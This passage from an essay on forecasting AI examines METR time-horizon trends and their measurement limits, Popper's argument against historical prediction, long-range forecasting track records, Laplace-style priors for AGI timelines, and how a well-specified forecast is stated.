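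Statistics alone cannot determine which rate to use. Farmer and Lafond's results favour a long record, because the rates of progress they measured were usually stable. But if AI progress did speed up in 2024, including older models makes the estimated pace too slow. Using only recent models avoids this but leaves few data points for fitting the trend. METR's January update re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of which were the best of their time. One or two unusually good releases near the end of such a short record can change the slope of the trend line a lot.

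METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. That range alone puts the projected date for a working month anywhere from March to October 2027. METR gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time, which is based on even less data. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The old version of the test gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two recent periods, compared with 131 and 89 on the new version. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new version and that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter, mostly because the tasks had changed.

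*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, argues that the faster pace won't last. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to companies spending more on reinforcement learning. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on this can easily increase the amount tenfold, but one that already spends half can at most double it unless the whole budget grows. The analysis therefore expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. A trend line doesn't account for such limits, so even a perfectly measured rate since 2024 could be wrong for 2028.

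The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but those data ended in March 2025.

### Why the test stopped working

The starting figure of 12 hours is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the specific number literally. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would reach a working month in July 2026 if it started at 66 hours, and in November 2027 if it started at 5.3 hours. That gap is wider than the one between the dates given by the fastest and slowest doubling times.

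Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't in order to measure the model. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few tasks remained that could show where its abilities ended.

Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks, and the test has nothing much longer. Its 50% horizon then lies beyond 16 hours, where there are no data. The estimate depends on b, the term in the curve's formula that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is 37 hours if b is 1 and 87 hours if b is 0.5. A few lucky or unlucky runs on long tasks can change b enough to move the estimate from one to the other.

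The Opus 4.6 estimate was about twice that of the previous leader, which was only two months older, but the uncertainty was larger than the increase. Lee therefore wrote in April that the recent apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

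The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

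This could make progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, because the best models passed through the easy stretch in those years. But it can't explain all of the recent speed. By METR's January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November. The horizon doubled about every 113 days over that period, and all of that growth came after the easy stretch.

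### The November results

METR published updated measurements by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the new tests include much longer tasks than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

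OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about 210 days after Opus 4.6. From a starting horizon of 12 hours, the three doubling times would have predicted about 62, 37 and 25 hours by then. A working week of 40 hours is closest to the middle prediction. This supports the 131-day doubling time only weakly, because the starting figure was so uncertain. Reaching 40 hours by September means a doubling time of about 90 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 8 hours, and 210 days if it was 20. The new tasks may also have shifted the scale, as they did in January.

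A new projection from 40 hours in September, with a doubling time of 110 days, reaches a working month in April 2027. The companies' best internal models may get there earlier, since METR's chart covers only public models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to project even one year ahead. In January she expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend alone would have given a little under 20 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. If the November figure is right, the result is at or above the upper end of the range she thought likely.

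### A month of what kind of work?

Even with an accurate projection of METR's trend, it would still be unclear what a working month on its scale means. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few of them penalize mistakes.

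His conclusion is too strong, because a test on artificial tasks can still show that one model is much better than another, and METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. But he is right that the number of hours doesn't carry over to ordinary jobs. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Faisal says that in the November update no model reached the required standard on work requiring judgement.

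Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can complete in real research are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

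The data cover five months, an even shorter record than METR's, and come mainly from one company. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. Staff may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate. Still, Naam's measure is closer to what most people want to know. Both trends could be correct if AI improves much faster at tasks that a computer can check, as Cunningham and colleagues think it might. In that case, METR's horizon could reach 167 hours in 2027 while an AI that can do an ordinary employee's work for a month remains years away.

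## What can no forecasting method settle in advance?

Longer records and better tests would make many technology forecasts more accurate, but some uncertainty would remain because future technology depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was enough to show that no one can predict the course of history. If he was right, nobody can know that a superhuman networked intelligence is inevitable.

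### Popper's argument against predicting history

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was what he called historicism, which covers theories such as Marx's that claim to predict humanity's future by finding the laws or rhythms of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes his argument from the book's preface. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

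1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails.

The second step of Popper's argument is the key one, as an essay from Mises Wire points out. Popper reasoned that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in 1981 with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When his friend asks what a wheel is, he has to describe one, and in doing so he invents it. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If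 the proof is sound, it also applies to a superintelligence.

But the Stone Age man could have predicted that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads, without knowing how. A mathematician in 1990 could have given odds that someone would prove Fermat's Last Theorem by 2000, though nobody yet knew the proof that Andrew Wiles would complete in 1994. Cost forecasts avoid Popper's problem in the same way. Farmer and Lafond used a formula to estimate a range for the future price of solar panels without predicting any specific improvement to them.

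Popper accepted part of this reply. According to McDonough, Popper immediately added that his argument doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction, and gave the example of economic theories that predict what will happen under certain conditions.

A forecast of rates or costs still depends on unknown discoveries, because it assumes that they will occur about as often as past ones did and matter about as much. Popper insisted that a trend is not a law, and wrote that a trend such as population growth can last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the decade after his book came out.

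Popper's argument therefore allows probabilistic and conditional predictions, but not certainty about the course of history. The claim that a global brain is inevitable requires knowing that no future discovery will lead people elsewhere. His argument doesn't support the claim that it will never come either, since that requires knowing what people won't discover.

### When the measure misses the ability

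A forecaster can predict a number correctly and still be wrong about what people want to know. In 1964 forecasters expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. By 2000 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, had beaten the world champion.

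Tests designed for people work because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also remember what a client said last week and notice when a question makes no sense. Examiners don't test these abilities because they can take them for granted, but a machine might pass the exam without having either.

A program can also get a good score for the wrong reason. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that neural networks they had trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals did significantly worse, in three of five comparisons, on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on. They also found that a network could identify, almost without error, which hospital system an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% elsewhere, so knowing the hospital was enough to get a fairly good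 score. A forecast based on the original scores would therefore have been partly a forecast of how well a program could recognise hospitals.

Computing power is an even less direct measure of ability, because it is only one ingredient. The same computer can run a modern language model or ELIZA, the 1960s chat program. So even if we knew when a $1,000 machine would match the brain's computing power, we wouldn't know when someone would work out what to run on it.

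Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AI will reach a certain score by 2030, but only 50% sure that an AI with that score could do a particular job. If an AI must reach that score to do the job, the chance of having one that can do it by 2030 is 45%. Past scores can help a lot in estimating the 90%, but much less in estimating the 50%, because nobody has yet seen what an AI with that score can do.

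### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A prediction about technology, unlike one about an eclipse, can affect the outcome, because the people who build the technology may act on it. Moore's law began as an observation about chips. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry published roadmaps setting out what each future generation of chips would need and when. Makers of lenses, chemicals and machine tools could then aim for the same dates. Gordon Moore said that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

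The steadiness of Moore's law is partly evidence of how well an industry can coordinate when its customers keep paying, and weaker evidence that technology progresses at a fixed rate regardless of what people plan. Planning also has limits. The industry stopped publishing its international roadmap in 2016, when each new generation of chips had become much harder and more expensive to produce.

A prediction can also help prevent what it predicts. McDonough argues that Marx did this when he published his account of capitalism's weaknesses, because capitalists could read it and change how they treated workers. This is hard to prove, since they had other reasons to make concessions. The year 2000 computer bug is a clearer case. Programmers warned that many systems stored years as two digits and would confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs,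 by common estimates, and little went wrong. The warnings may have been exaggerated, as some people then concluded, but the lack of disasters doesn't show it, because nobody knows what would have happened without the repairs.

Herbert Simon, whose own chess forecast was about thirty years out, showed in 1954 that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody issues a warning, and each percentage point in a published warning prompts enough precautions to cut the chance by half a point. The real chance after publishing a forecast of p is then

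30% − 0.5p.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 30% chance of disaster, and people react in ways that lower the real chance to 15%. Had she published 20%, their reaction would have brought the real chance to 20%, and her forecast would have been right. She can work this out in advance only if she knows how people will react, and nobody knows this for warnings about superintelligence. The proposals to slow AI development in 2026 show that warnings can influence companies and politicians, but not how much the danger changes as a result.

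A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by giving two figures, one that assumes nobody responds to the forecast and one that includes the likely response. Readers who confuse the two will think the first forecast was wrong when the warning in fact led people to prevent the outcome.

### How have long-range forecasts done?

Popper's objection would matter less if people had a good record of predicting decades ahead. Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more but found it hard to learn much of value. He thought the reviews by Albright, by Kott and Perconti, and by Fye and colleagues all had serious limitations. He commissioned a new study from the researchers behind one of these reviews, but its results were also hard to learn from.

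Many of the old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but gave no standard of accuracy for "reliable". Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.2 billion. Even precise forecasts can be difficult to check years later if nobody collected the right statistics or the sources disagree.

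The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can judge their calibration. Reviewers usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts against, so they couldn't tell whether forecasts succeeded because of good judgement or easy questions. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, because nobody seemed to be planning to check their answers. Muehlhauser adds that most studies can't show why some forecasts did better than others, and that old forecasting exercises may differ too much from the decisions people face now.

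In a later, better test, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and other well-educated people had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various national borders would change. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

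Each forecast's score was the squared gap between its probability and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 and a non-event as 0. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. When specialists thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

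The nuclear specialists did better than even a formula that used the actual rate at which countries went nuclear, which the forecasters didn't have. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that when a case where a country went nuclear was paired with one where it didn't, the specialists' 25-year forecasts put the two in the right order 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the others.

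This is evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead on some subjects. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes, and they say they were asking easy questions in a calm period of history. In 1988, for example, it was already clear that Pakistan was more likely to build a bomb than Sweden. We have no similar planets to compare with ours, so we can't work out how often a global brain appears.

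The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up. A steady risk of 10% every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years, but most of those who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their figure for the longer period by less than a steady risk would imply.

A good record can also depend on a disaster not happening. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. Until an unprecedented event happens, forecasters who dismiss it will look more accurate than those who worry about it.

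### What does ignorance alone imply?

Suppose a forecaster knows only that researchers have been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and have not succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that turns this into a probability. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

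k / (n + k + 1).

After 70 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this rule as the starting point for a more careful method. He counted 64 years of failure and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, then explained why he didn't trust that figure. One problem is that the answer depends on when the forecaster starts counting:

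| Counting from | Years without AGI by 2026 | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1800, during the industrial revolution | 226 | 4% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2000, when computing power like the brain's may have become affordable | 26 | 27% |

The estimate can also depend on what counts as a trial. Counting months instead of years only raises today's estimate from 12.3% to 12.5%. But in 1956, with no earlier failures to count, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years using yearly trials and 99% using monthly ones. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does particularly badly when success should take a long time and the record is short.

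A trial could instead be a year of work by one researcher. If the field does as much work in the next ten years as it has done since 1956, the rule gives about a 50% chance of AGI in that decade. Changing the definition of a trial quadruples the estimate, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about how hard AGI is.

The rule also begins by giving the very first trial a 50% chance of success. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that this is why it usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower figure, 1/N. In his simplest version, the chance of success in the next k years is

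k / (N + n + k − 1),

which is Laplace's rule when N is 2. He chose N by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. For example, he listed 11 major achievements that scientific fields had pursued, and found that they took a median of 75 years. He favoured values of N from 100 to 1,000, with a central estimate of 300. After 70 years of failure, these give chances of 5.6%, 0.9% and 2.6% for the next ten years. When he also allowed for the growing amount of research and computing, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He considered all his comparisons fairly weak.

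Seventy years of failure to build AGI are only modest evidence against it arriving soon. In Davidson's method, if the chance of AGI was 1 in 300 in the first year, it is still 1 in 370 now, because it is unsurprising that such a hard project has taken more than 70 years. Under this method, anyone who gives AGI a much lower chance than Davidson does must mostly have thought it extremely difficult from the beginning.

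The method also leaves out everything people have learned about AI except that AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson thought this made its near-term estimates too high in 2021, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Newer evidence can raise the estimates. Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance, or odds of 10 to 71. If the progress since 2021 is four times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 40 to 71, or a 36% chance. The factor of four is invented, and choosing a realistic one requires the arguments about trends and benchmarks that Laplace's rule seemed to make unnecessary.

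Under Laplace's rule, the probability of AGI approaches 100% over a long enough period. Counting from 1956, it reaches 50% in 2097. This follows from assuming that the chance is the same every year and isn't exactly zero. Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, so its probability levels off below 100%.

### Does uncertainty mean nothing drastic will happen?

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat uncertainty as a reason to relax. The economist Tyler Cowen came close to this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the beginning of the printing press had any real idea what it would change, and that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", considered every specific scenario "pretty unlikely", and called human extinction a distant possibility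 like all the others. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen was inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He said people had made the same mistake about timing for years, assuming that advanced AI was far away because nobody knew when it would arrive.

Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but hardly anyone would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred possibilities, from missionaries to an empty wreck, with "the aliens kill everyone" as one of them, wouldn't make the chance of death 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and a clever person can always add more.

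History doesn't provide an obvious figure either. Someone could argue that AI won't kill everyone because none of a hundred major inventions has, or that it will replace us because more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones. In both cases, the person is choosing the comparison that suits the conclusion, much as a forecaster can choose the starting date for Laplace's rule.

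Each scenario can be unlikely, as Cowen claims, and a drastic change can still be likely overall. If there are a hundred possible futures with a 1% chance each, and forty of them involve an enormous upheaval, the chance of an upheaval is 40%. Cowen would probably agree, because his essay predicts that AI will cause great upheavals, and in 2025 he and Avital Balwit published *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* He was agnostic about particular scenarios, including extinction. Another of his reasons for going ahead with AI was that the calm period most Americans had lived through was ending anyway.

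Alexander says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But if AGI might arrive in the 2030s, the 2040s, the 2050s or not at all, those four possibilities can't each have a 50% chance, because the probabilities would add up to 200%. Someone who knows nothing about the question has to decide how to divide up the possibilities before they can assign probabilities. Alexander presented his own 33% estimate for extinction from AI as the result of thinking about the question, not of total uncertainty.

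A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* suggests that real uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Uncertainty should also temper predictions about dates. Someone who believes that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next hundred years gives it a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten, and would need to know something about what prevents it from coming that soon to be sure that it won't.

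### What a responsible forecast states

Tetlock and colleagues recommend wording a forecast so that a clairvoyant who knows the whole future could say whether it comes true without asking what it means. "A global brain will emerge this century" fails this test. To pass, a forecast needs a definition and a date. It also needs a probability, so that someone can later check the forecaster's calibration, and the conditions under which that probability applies.

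Finally, a forecast should state what evidence would change the forecaster's mind. Tetlock and colleagues complain that neither side in the debate about long-range forecasting has done this, so each can explain away almost any result. The same is true of many people who argue about the singularity.

Here is an invented forecast about a superhuman networked intelligence:

| Part | What the forecast says |
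|---|---|
| Definition | A network of people and AI agents solves at least 25 of 50 research problems chosen in advance by an independent panel. Its best member, working alone with the same total time and computing power, solves no more than 5. |
| Date | By 31 December 2036 |
| Probability | 30%, if the conditions hold |
| Conditions | No war between major powers and no binding international ban on advanced AI |
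| What would change it | A smaller trial in 2029. The probability rises to 45% if the network clearly beats its best member, and falls to 20% if it doesn't. |

The forecaster's current forecast must equal the average of her possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. If she gives the network a 40% chance of success in the 2029 trial, and would forecast 45% after a success and 20% after a failure, the average is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20%, or 30%, which matches her current forecast. If the average were 40%, she should already have raised her forecast.

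To estimate what will actually happen, readers also need the chance that the conditions hold. Suppose that chance is 80%, and the network has a 30% chance of succeeding if they hold and a 5% chance if they don't. Its overall chance of succeeding is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, or 25%.
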